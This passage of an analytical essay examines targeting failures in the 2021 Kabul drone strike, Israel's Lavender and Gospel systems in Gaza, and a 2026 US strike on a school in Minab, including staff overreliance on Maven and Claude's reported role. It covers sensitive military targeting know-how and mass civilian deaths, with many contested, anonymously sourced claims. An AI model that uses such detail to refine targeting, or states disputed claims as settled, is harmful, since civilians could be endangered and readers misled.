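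At 4:53 p.m., two minutes after the car pulled in, a drone fired a Hellfire missile at it. The commander of the strike cell, the team in Qatar that directed such attacks, could approve the strike without asking anyone more senior. McKenzie said the cell chose that moment because the car was parked, which should have reduced the danger to civilians. The missile killed three men and seven children. The Center for Civilians in Conflict lists the youngest, Hayat, as two years old.

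The team thought the blast was larger than a Hellfire alone would cause, and the Pentagon took that as a sign of explosives in the car. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it a "righteous strike". Investigators later decided that a propane tank behind the car was the most likely cause of the larger blast. The mistaken belief that Ahmadi was a bomber had therefore also influenced the assessment of the damage.

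Reporters found the error by using other sources. On 11 September, Michigan Public's *Reports* (2021) summarised investigations by the New York Times and the Washington Post that concluded the car had carried water. The Times had traced Ahmadi's day through security cameras. Six days later, McKenzie admitted the mistake and said his investigators had used some of the Times's material.

### What the observations were worth

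McKenzie said the strike had not been rushed, because the team had spent eight hours comparing what it saw with the available intelligence. He also said his forces didn't have time to study the target's normal habits. Both statements may be accurate, but almost nothing the team watched for could have shown that Ahmadi was harmless. White Corollas and people carrying water were common in Kabul.

Weak observations can produce great confidence, as these invented figures show. Suppose that after the first stop there was a 5% chance that the driver was a bomber, and the team then saw four more suspicious things. If each was 1.5 times as likely with a bomber as with an ordinary driver, the chance would rise to 21%. If the team treated each as five times as likely, it would reach 97%. If each was equally likely with both, the chance would stay at 5%, however many such things the team saw.

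The first figure may have been too high. McKenzie maintained that point one was an ISIS-K site, from which rockets were launched the next day. But Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike for the defense secretary and thought the error was probably in linking sound intelligence to that house and car. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that he said US forces never tracked the Corolla the intelligence described.

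Identifying the aid organisation's office would have been a better test. By McKenzie's timeline the car spent more than three and a half of the eight hours there, yet the strike cell apparently didn't know what the building was. The team might have found out from a list of aid offices or by calling someone who knew the neighbourhood, and they could have checked that morning without losing sight of the car. Learning that it was an aid office would have given them an ordinary explanation for the stops, the passengers and the bags, though it wouldn't have proved Ahmadi innocent, since an attacker could work at one.

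By late afternoon the car was 3 km from the airport, and the earlier bombing there made any delay look dangerous. A car bomb at the airport could have killed far more than ten people. But checking earlier in the day would have carried little risk. US forces had also closed the airport gates, so an attacker could have reached fewer people. The urgency justified the surveillance and perhaps a quick decision at the end, but not the failure to find out where the car had been parked all day.

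### The inspector general's findings

Said had no connection with operations in Afghanistan. He interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. His full report is secret, so the public knows his findings mainly from a press briefing on 3 November 2021.

He found that confirmation bias had led the team to see ordinary behaviour as threatening, and that communication was poor. Support staff operating the drones and analysing the intelligence could add context only through a secure chat system. The video showed evidence of a child in the compound two minutes before launch, but nobody in the cell noticed it. Just Security cites press reports that CIA analysts elsewhere had seen signs of children and that their warning didn't reach the operators in time.

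Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* quotes Said as saying that he had weeks to study data the team had to digest in hours. A slower look at the same video was enough to find a child. It would have helped much less in finding out who Ahmadi was, because the video didn't show his employer or what was in the containers.

Said found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him calling the failure an "aggregate process breakdown". He thought it was reasonable to treat the car as a threat, given the intelligence and the recent bombing. He left any discipline to commanders, and in December 2021 the Pentagon announced that nobody would be punished.

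His legal conclusion is hard to test without the report. The team was honest, but the law also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Whether the strike was lawful may therefore depend on whether the team could reasonably have identified the aid office during those eight hours. Even if nobody committed a crime, the strike could still have been unlawful, because a state can be responsible when no individual is guilty.

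Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, doubted that the review provided real accountability and said it left serious concerns unaddressed. The Intercept (2021) called the evidence behind such strikes "razor thin". The former official writing for Just Security had some sympathy for the operators but thought Said's remedies were too modest. He also objected to treating the strike as unique, because the methods that failed had developed over many years and other drone strikes relied on them. Many of those strikes were in remote places where no newspaper could reconstruct a victim's day from security camera footage.

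### An assigned challenger

Said's best-known recommendation was to put someone in the strike cell whose job is to question the identification, a role the military calls a *red team*. He told reporters this person would point out that seemingly hostile activity "could also be very benign" (Associated Press, 2021).

Said reported that no one involved in the strike had raised a concern. An assigned challenger would have raised one, at least formally. People who want to help prevent another bombing may not want to slow things down, and an assigned challenger doesn't have to volunteer to object. But a challenger looking at the same screen could only have said that the jugs might hold water, and the commander could have answered that they might hold explosives. To get any further, someone would have had to find out who used the office at the second compound.

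The challenger also needs some power to delay a strike. If the commander can note the objection and go ahead, the role may become a formality. An absolute veto would be dangerous in an emergency, because a real car bomb might reach the airport while the two argued. A reasonable compromise would let the challenger demand a specific, quick check unless the commander can say why waiting is too dangerous. Even then, the role might not have saved the Ahmadi family. An official familiar with the review told the Associated Press that better communication might have raised more doubts without preventing the strike.

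Said meant his recommendations only for urgent, defensive strikes in cities. Belgrade is a good reason to use challengers for planned strikes as well. In three CIA meetings, nobody asked the crucial question of how the officer had found the building. A challenger with no special knowledge of Belgrade could have asked it, and because the target was fixed, there would have been plenty of time to get an answer. The strike cell in Kabul needed some of what Tenet promised after Belgrade. If it had had a current list of aid offices, a challenger could have argued from better evidence than the video.

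## Gaza since 2023: approving targets listed by Lavender and the Gospel

An Israeli intelligence officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person in Gaza whom a program called Lavender had marked as a militant. The Belgrade reviewers had weeks to check their target, and the Kabul drone team had hours. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects the officer's account and says in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024, updated October 2026) that a trained analyst identifies every target.

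The war began after Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and abducting 240. By 10 November the IDF had attacked 15,000 targets in Gaza by its own count, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day during an 11-day campaign in 2021. These figures appear in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by the Israeli magazine and its sister publication, Local Call. Their reporters spoke to seven unnamed current and former members of Israeli intelligence.

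### Three tools and the people who use them

The Gospel, *Habsora* in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other objects as targets. The IDF describes it as a tool that combines data from separate databases and suggests which objects an analyst should look into. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army used to create about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that in 2021 the new system produced 100 a day. Sources told +972 Magazine that the Gospel's recommendations included the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group.

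Abraham (2024) interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’*, written for the same two publications. They said the Lavender program learns from data about known militants, looks for similar characteristics among almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gives each person a score from 1 to 100. Anyone above a chosen score becomes a potential target.

The full list of characteristics is secret. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar system without naming Lavender. The characteristics it gives as examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. The Jerusalem Post, relaying a Washington Post report, attributes much the same list to Lavender, citing three people familiar with the systems. They also said that Lavender's scores fed into the Gospel, so the division between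 one tool for people and another for buildings may be less strict than it seems.

A third tool, Where's Daddy?, reportedly tracks listed people and alerts an officer when one of them enters his family's home. The officer then marks the house for bombing.

According to the officers, people made several of the important choices. Someone set the threshold score, and officers decided whom to track. One officer said he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Officers also confirmed that each target was male and compared the expected civilian deaths with a limit. Two officers said the limit for a junior militant was 15 or 20 civilians during the first weeks, and another recalled that it fell to five and then rose again.

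### Twenty seconds per person

The army at first used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. Abraham reports that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets and found that it had identified about 90% correctly. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. Four of the six officers said the program had marked some 37,000 people.

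If the sample result held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people were wrongly marked. The 20-second figure comes from a senior officer, identified only as B., describing his own practice. He listened to a recording to confirm that the target had a man's voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. At that speed, checking all 37,000 people would take about 206 hours, which ten officers could complete in under three eight-hour shifts each.

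The voice check can catch the mistake if a militant has given his phone to his wife, but not if he has given it to his brother, who also has a man's voice. The tracking tool may then follow the phone to the brother's house. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes involved phones passed to another man or a son. The score, the voice check and the alert all depend on the same wrong link between a phone and a name, so they share the error. Proposals for a minimum review time would lengthen the check, but an officer could listen to the brother for ten minutes without learning whose phone it used to be.

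If analysts had instead spent half an hour on each person, looking for evidence that didn't come from the phone, the whole list would have taken 18,500 hours, or about 18 days for 100 analysts working ten hours a day. Finding each wrongly marked person would have taken an average of five hours if they had caught every mistake, and ten hours if they had caught half. The IDF's target division had hundreds of staff, although they had other work.

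One officer defended the shortcut by saying there is no time in a war to build a full case against every junior militant. B. added that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a reasonable argument for letting software propose names, but not for skipping the check afterwards.

The officers' remarks also suggest that waiting would often have carried little risk. One said the army used unguided bombs on junior militants because it didn't want to waste expensive ones on unimportant people. A target that unimportant is rarely too urgent for a half-hour check. A man left asleep at home might attack Israeli troops the next day, but a mistaken strike could kill him and up to 20 others.

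### What the 90% figure leaves unknown

Some of the uncertainty comes from chance in sampling. If the sample contained 300 people, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on the full list. The other problems are harder to measure.

Abraham's account leaves unclear what the checkers counted as a correct answer. He describes the result in one place as accuracy about a person's affiliation with Hamas and in another as accuracy about membership of its military wing. These differ because Hamas also ran Gaza's government, including the police and civil defence. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't regard as militants. If the checkers used the same broad definition, they would have marked Lavender correct when it identified a rescue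 worker as a target.

The size of the list gives another reason to suspect a broad definition. If 90% of 37,000 people were correctly marked, the list contained 33,300 militants. +972 Magazine reported that Israel estimated Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Islamic Jihad's members would make up some of the difference, so the figures don't contradict each other. But Lavender would have had to find a very large share of the militants Israel believed were there, while making few mistakes.

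The error rate also depends on the threshold. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores, and that superiors shouted at them to produce more. Suppose the sample was drawn from a list of 20,000 people, 10% of them wrongly marked, and a lower threshold then added 17,000 people, 30% of them wrongly marked. The longer list would contain 7,100 mistakes, or 19%, but an officer relying on the sample would still expect 10%. In the yearbook of the European Institute of the Mediterranean, Sylvia (2025) notes that a low enough threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate, even with accurate systems.

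The war may also have made the clues less reliable. Moving house often might distinguish a militant from his neighbours in peacetime, but it was very weak evidence after 13 October 2023, when Israel told 1.1 million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes. One officer said that Palestinians constantly change phones during a war. It isn't known whether the IDF later repeated the sample check.

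Finally, the sample tested only whether people had been identified correctly, not whether their locations were right. Officers told Abraham that on several occasions a bomb hit a house when the target wasn't inside, because nobody had verified his location in real time. If the identity, the phone and the location were each right 90% of the time, and the mistakes were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time.

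### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF calls the claim that its systems choose targets autonomously "completely false". In its reply to the Guardian's reporting on Lavender, it said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said the database isn't a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack.

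Under the procedures the IDF describes, a trained analyst must examine the basis for any suggestion from the Gospel, using the original sources and any other relevant information. An analyst can't identify someone as a lawful target merely because the person appears in Lavender. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the analyst's conclusion. A separate operational commander decides whether to strike, after considering legal, humanitarian and other advice. The IDF says the tools produce no new intelligence and no orders to attack, and that they make mistakes less likely by helping analysts find relevant information.

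The IDF also denies approving civilian deaths by category. Its procedures require staff to weigh the military advantage of each strike against the expected civilian harm. It told the Guardian that it treats members of organised armed groups as lawful targets, that this policy didn't change during the war, and that most of its munitions are precision-guided. It blames Hamas for operating from homes, hospitals and schools, and denies having had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. In a statement to the Washington Post, carried by the NZ Herald, it said the tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage". Neither the Guardian reply nor the longer statement mentions Where's Daddy?

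### How far the two accounts conflict

Much of the reply concerns what the rules require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate, since a unit under pressure can treat a voice check as enough even when a directive requires an independent examination. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a larger scale. In November 2023 its spokesperson said that the Gospel allowed automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace".

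The officers and the IDF do contradict each other about whether the IDF has software that predicts who is a militant. An earlier lecture supports the officers. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, introduced as Colonel Yoav, told an audience at Tel Aviv University about a system that finds "dangerous people" by comparing them with known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and chose a threshold, and that the system had helped to find Hamas missile commanders in 2021. He didn't name Lavender, and he stressed that people make the decisions, but his description is hard to reconcile with the IDF's statement that it uses no such system.

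The officers' accounts have weaknesses too. Fortune (2024) could not verify them because the officers were unnamed. The accounts also disagree about dates. E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but the army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. B. said in one passage that his unit didn't go through targets one by one, and in another that he checked dozens a day, though he may have been describing different stages. The number of people on the list who were attacked is unknown.

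Later studies add less confirmation than one might expect from their number. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), a review from the University of Southern Denmark, includes the Gaza tools as one of its three main cases.

Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that people without privileged access can hardly establish what role a system played in a particular strike, so they treat the reports as signs of a trend. They also question the term "decision support", because such systems can weaken human judgement as well as assist it. In 2025 Sylvia wrote that the IDF still hadn't allowed access to its systems. Anyone studying them from outside depends heavily on the same few officers. The Washington Post's three informants may be an exception, unless some of them had also spoken to Abraham.

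Legal criticism has continued. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that concludes Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the IDF used in Gaza relied on approximations and faulty data.

### Thousands of separate approvals

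In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that people disputing the individual checks miss the larger problem. Because the law examines attacks one at a time, officers can approve thousands of strikes without anyone judging the total harm. He calls the campaign a genocide and thinks Israel could not have carried it out on that scale without AI. He also recounts a report that, two days into the war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck only 1,500 targets, not 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets.

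Ben Daniel is right that no check on a single nomination can limit the total. His claim about AI is harder to establish, because people also changed the policy. According to the officers, after 7 October the army began treating every member of Hamas's military wing as a target who could be bombed at home, a practice it had previously reserved for senior commanders. It also raised the permitted number of civilian deaths. Software made this policy much easier to carry out, but even a perfectly accurate list would have led to strikes on family homes. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, and no public record shows how many resulted from either tool's nominations.

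### Records that could settle the disagreement

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reports without access to the IDF's systems. An independent investigator would need records from the autumn of 2023 as well as access to the software, because the main disagreement is about what officers did with its results.

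| Question | Record to examine | Would support the officers | Would support the IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| How closely did analysts look? | Logs of review times and opened files | Reviews of seconds, with only a recording opened | Analysts regularly opened the underlying intelligence |
| Did the reviews stop mistakes? | Share of men on the list whom analysts rejected | Almost none | Around 10%, if the sample was right |
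| What did "90% accurate" mean? | The sample's definition, threshold and evidence | A broad definition, or a check against the same data | A legal definition and separate evidence |
| Was a high score enough? | Files for a random selection of strikes | No evidence beyond the score and the voice | Independent evidence in each file |

The rate at which analysts rejected names may be the most useful figure. If one man in ten on the list was there by mistake and analysts actually examined each case, they should have rejected thousands of people. A low rate could also mean that someone had already removed the doubtful names, so an investigator would need earlier versions of the list as well.

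These records would show how the IDF checked its targets but not how often it was wrong. To estimate the error rate, investigators would have to identify the people killed in a random sample of strikes, much as Israel's Supreme Court required after targeted killings in its 2006 judgment. That would be difficult now that so many homes and witnesses are gone. The IDF could far more easily publish review times and rejection rates in aggregate, without exposing an informant or revealing how it intercepts calls.

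## Minab in 2026: a school struck on an old database entry

On the morning of 28 February 2026, US Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US target records still listed the building as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, although a wall had separated it from the neighbouring Guard base for about ten years. The school had its own website and was visible on commercial satellite images, so anyone could have checked this target, which outsiders can't do for most of the names on Lavender's list in Gaza.

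The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what the public knows about the US decisions comes from officials who spoke anonymously. The New York Times (2026) reported the investigators' preliminary findings on 11 March. In July, CNN reported that staff had ignored warnings about old intelligence, and The New Arab summarised that report in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which draws on officials directly involved in the inquiry and ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). All three accounts attribute the strike to outdated data, but how much the software contributed is less clear.

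### The strike and the death toll

The Associated Press reconstructed the morning of the strike in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and the school's staff started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. The time of the strike is uncertain. In *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post report that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the provincial governor put it at around 10:45, but a father said he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first missile hit.

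Officials cited by Bloomberg say two Tomahawks struck the school and its grounds. The Associated Press could not establish how many missiles hit, but its analysis of satellite images found damage to at least five buildings in the compound.

A Tomahawk usually flies to coordinates that planners set before launch, so no aircrew was above the school to see children in the yard. Unless a drone was filming the site, nobody looked at the target just before the strike.

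Estimates of the death toll vary. A Reuters report, carried by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, cited Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva for a figure of 150 students dead and the Iranian Red Crescent for a count of 175 dead. Iranian state media soon settled on 168. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. The New Arab cites state media for a higher count of 168 children and 14 teachers.

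Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths, spent months matching names to public records. It identified 157 people: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168. Its count of 157 is the most reliable minimum because everyone in it is named, whereas the official figure of 168 comes from Iran's government, which used the deaths heavily in propaganda. The official figure is still within the Airwars range. The exact total may never be known, because the explosions left many bodies unrecognisable.

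President Trump said on 7 March that Iran was responsible, and on 14 July he told Fox News that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. The physical evidence strongly contradicts him. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile. The United States was the only country using Tomahawks in the war, and neither Iran nor Israel has any. Officials cited by Bloomberg say some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had struck the school.

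### Ten years of signs that the building was a school

The building once belonged to the base, so the original entry was probably correct. The table combines dates from the Washington Post, Reuters, CNN and Bloomberg. The New York Times dates the fence less precisely, to between 2013 and 2016.

| Date | Sign of the change | Where someone could find it |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | None yet: the building and the base share one compound | Satellite images |
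| 2015 to 2016 | A wall and separate entrances | Satellite images |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area | Google Earth |
| 2018 | Brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | Commercial satellite images |
| 2019 | An analyst's remarks about changes to the site | A US system with no link to the main targeting database |
| 2025 | Photographs of pupils and the coloured walls | The school's website |

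Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, calls the changes subtle and suggests that reviewers would have had little reason for doubt unless they compared old and new images. That is fair for some of the signs, since a new wall proves little and a military site could also have a football pitch. But The New York Times also found that the watchtowers near the building had gone, it had three public entrances, and its walls were blue and pink. An analyst who saw all that in one clear image should at least have asked what the building was for. Either nobody examined a recent image, or somebody looked only to confirm that a building stood at the right coordinates.

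Albergotti also notes that a simple internet search could have prevented the strike, and that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. The search would have been an independent check, because a school's website doesn't depend on a US intelligence database.

Accounts differ on what the analyst discovered in 2019. Bloomberg reported that the analyst noticed and logged modifications to the site. A US official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the discovery did not spread widely enough among intelligence and military staffs. The difference matters because identifying the building as a school should have taken it off the target list, whereas a note about a new wall would have been a reason to look again. In either version, the people developing targets in 2026 didn't have the information. In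 1999, US staff had likewise known the right address of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but nobody corrected the databases.

### From an old entry to a first-day target

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, keeps a database of thousands of potential targets. Each has an identification number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. One person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the war, was probably responsible for this entry. It's worrying that an insider was not sure which office was responsible, though the investigators may have settled the question since.

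According to The New York Times, the DIA passed Centcom a code that labelled the school a military target, and Centcom officers used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates. When such data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to update them with images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures. In March, the newspaper's sources could not explain why nobody had updated the data.

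The Guard's navy had been a low priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, so the navy's database entries had probably received little attention for years. In February 2026 the navy became one of Centcom's main targets, and Centcom had to use those entries for an attack almost at once.

The precise label is also disputed. Officials cited by Bloomberg say the database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One of the Washington Post's sources said the building had been identified as a factory, and another knew only of an arms depot in the same area. A factory on a Guard base could fit both the Bloomberg account and the first Post source's, but the mention of a depot raises the possibility that somebody confused two buildings. The later accounts make an outdated label more likely.

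CNN's three sources say the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts to remind staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". The sources believe this contributed directly to the strike. The New Arab names none of them, and Centcom did not answer its questions. If the sources are right, the military was reminded to make a check that would probably have saved the school, and chose to go ahead without it.

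According to officials cited by Bloomberg, the administration demanded an overwhelming air assault in the last days of February, which left less time to finalise the target list. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. The officials said planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and that delaying the entire attack might have cost American and Israeli lives.

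That justifies speed for the attack as a whole but doesn't explain why this building had to be in the first wave. The New York Times found that US forces struck the base again within about two hours. Planners could have held any building with an unresolved alert for a later wave, until somebody had looked at a new image.

The work would also have been possible. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 targets had triggered an alert, and comparing each with a recent image took half an hour. That would take 450 hours, or one ten-hour day for 45 analysts. These figures are invented, but the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency together have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military commands. Some would have had other urgent work, but the United States had spent decades preparing target lists for a war with Iran and chose the day the war began.

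The number of alerts matters for judging the people who ignored them. If nearly every old entry triggered one, staff may have come to see the alerts as a formality, which would be a fault in the platform's design as well as in their behaviour. If only a few dozen targets had alerts, ignoring them would be much harder to excuse. The number of alerts is not public, and neither are the names of the people who decided to proceed.

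The approver is also unknown. A former defence official told the Washington Post that approval usually comes from a commander of three-star rank or higher. That commander may have seen only a nomination for a Guard facility, with no sign that the evidence was old or that staff had bypassed an alert. If so, a human would still have made the decision, but without any indication of what to question.

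### What Maven did and what staff expected of it

The Maven Smart System was central to this process. It combines more than 150 kinds of data, including satellite images and other intelligence, and displays them together so that commanders can plan and coordinate operations. Staff can use it to find possible targets, rank them and match them with weapons. Albergotti reports that it cuts planning from hours or days to minutes.

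According to officials cited by Bloomberg, someone entered the school into Maven under its old classification, along with many other potential targets, and it then appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare proposed lists, including assessing how each target served the operation's objectives, but Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes.

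Ranking targets by military value doesn't test whether they are still military. If a database wrongly lists a building as a naval facility, and the navy is a high priority, software that works as intended may rank the false entry near the top. Maven could have made the old database error more dangerous in this way.

According to the officials, some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and thought it would flag stale information or inconsistencies. The officials did not know why. A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for data quality, but added that users of such tools often develop an understanding that differs from the contract.

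Palantir may be right about the contract, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. Several former senior US military officials now work for the company. Some of them have high-level clearances at Centcom's headquarters, where they keep the software running. It is not known whether they or anyone else corrected the staff's expectations. Each side could have believed the other was checking the age of the data.

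The reported alerts complicate this explanation. If Maven produced them, it did flag old intelligence, and the problem was that people disregarded the flags. If they came from separate software, staff might have dismissed them partly because they trusted Maven to catch anything serious. Different people may also have made each mistake. CNN's account, as relayed, refers only to the "target-development platform", so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

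Officials at first played down the role of AI, telling The New York Times in March that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and probably reflected a common human mistake. Albergotti's sources likewise blamed the people who gather intelligence and maintain the target lists. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the disaster, because it can search far more material than a human analyst.

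These accounts conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. The March accounts concern the source of the error, almost certainly a database entry that nobody had updated, while the later claim about overreliance concerns why nobody caught it. People can make an error and then miss it because they expect a machine to catch it. The September account deserves somewhat more weight on the second point, since its sources took part in an investigation that had barely started when the earlier stories appeared. But those sources are still anonymous, and nobody outside the investigation can check their claims against the file.

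The school at Minab was already mislabelled in the database, so the strike didn't depend on software mistaking a school for something else in a photograph. An often-quoted figure about Maven therefore has little bearing on this case, because it measures object recognition. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The system has also probably changed since then.

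### Claude's reported role

Five people told the Washington Post that both the US and Israeli militaries were using Maven, and the newspaper reported that Anthropic's Claude partly powered the American version. Two people familiar with its use said the pairing of Maven and Claude had sped up the campaign.

Claude's role in handling any one target is much less certain. The New York Times reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti describes a narrower role, scanning and summarising documents. The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested targets, issued coordinates and ranked the targets, but didn't attribute this work to Claude specifically.

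None of these reports establishes that Claude processed the Minab entry. It might have summarised the file, helped to rank the target or played no part. Amnesty International USA says Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's AI to select targets in Iran. A former defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, and warned against assuming that Maven or generative AI were involved in the mistake.

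Records could probably settle the matter. If Claude summarised the file, investigators would need to see which documents it received and whether its summary mentioned the age of the evidence. The summary could not have included the 2019 remarks if they were not among those documents.

### The review that civilian-harm staff did not make

After the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to prevent civilian deaths. The teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess who might be there and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. According to people with direct knowledge, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut several of these teams by roughly 90% overall, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's own team went from ten members to one.

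Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials cited by Bloomberg attributed this to the cuts and to a separate decision to leave the teams out of planning and operations. Such reviews weren't mandatory but had become routine in recent years. The officials said it was unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

The team's check would have had a better chance of catching the error than most of the reviews that did take place. Mapping the area around a target includes finding out what the neighbouring buildings are for, and an ordinary map or business directory could have revealed the school without the DIA's database. But if the team had consulted only existing military records, it would have repeated the error.

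A small team can also review only so many targets. At half an hour per target, one person would need 50 ten-hour days to review 1,000 targets, while the former team of ten would need five. Even the larger team would have had to start early or concentrate on places where civilians were likely to be. Restoring the staff would have achieved little unless they were also given a part in planning.

Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon until 2025, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped his office's work on updating the no-strike lists, and that people there already knew the lists were out of date. The problem therefore predated the cuts, which removed some of the people trying to fix it. Bryant's point about the lists is more embarrassing than helpful to the office, which he has an obvious interest in defending.

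He told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". He is probably right to emphasise ordinary target development. Analysts should have checked an old entry even without a specialist team to remind them.

### Palantir's re-checking tool

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions search for facts that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The same person said the tool had already caught some anomalies.

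This is sensible, and it partly gives staff what they reportedly thought they already had. How well it works depends on what it searches. A tool that only rereads the target's file could detect that the newest item is ten years old, but not find a playground that the file doesn't mention. If the tool also searches recent images, unconnected intelligence systems and public websites, it could have found the school in several ways. It is unclear from the public description which kind Palantir built, and "some anomalies" could range from misspelt names to another school.

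A new checking tool can also affect how carefully staff review nominations. Suppose 20 of 1,000 nominations are invalid and human reviewers catch half of them, so ten get through. A new tool catches eight of the 20. If the reviewers work as carefully as before and catch half of the other 12, only six get through. If they rely on the tool alone, all 12 get through, two more than without the tool.

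CNN's report suggests that the problem in February may have been that officials could proceed despite an alert. If so, a better tool would not solve it, because officials could ignore more accurate alerts too. Somebody would still have to decide whether an unresolved warning stops a strike and who has the authority to override it.

### The UN mission's finding and the US reply

In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran concluded there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence", the Los Angeles Times reported. The mission classified the crime as launching indiscriminate attacks that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects, according to the Hindustan Times. It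 reached the same conclusion about a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people and scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes.

White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly replied that the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, had "accomplished nothing for human rights". She said Iran was the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report, and a senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States "does not target civilians".

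That last statement may be true without answering the mission's criticism. At least in the quoted passages, the mission criticises inadequate checking, whether or not anyone intended to hit a school. Human Rights Watch (2026) had argued similarly in March that the military clearly failed to take all feasible precautions, even if it did not attack the children deliberately.

The evidence for a breach of the duty to verify is strong. The target was a fixed building, the attacker chose the date, and checking a recent image or searching the internet would have taken very little effort. It's difficult to see why a force with US resources could not have done either.

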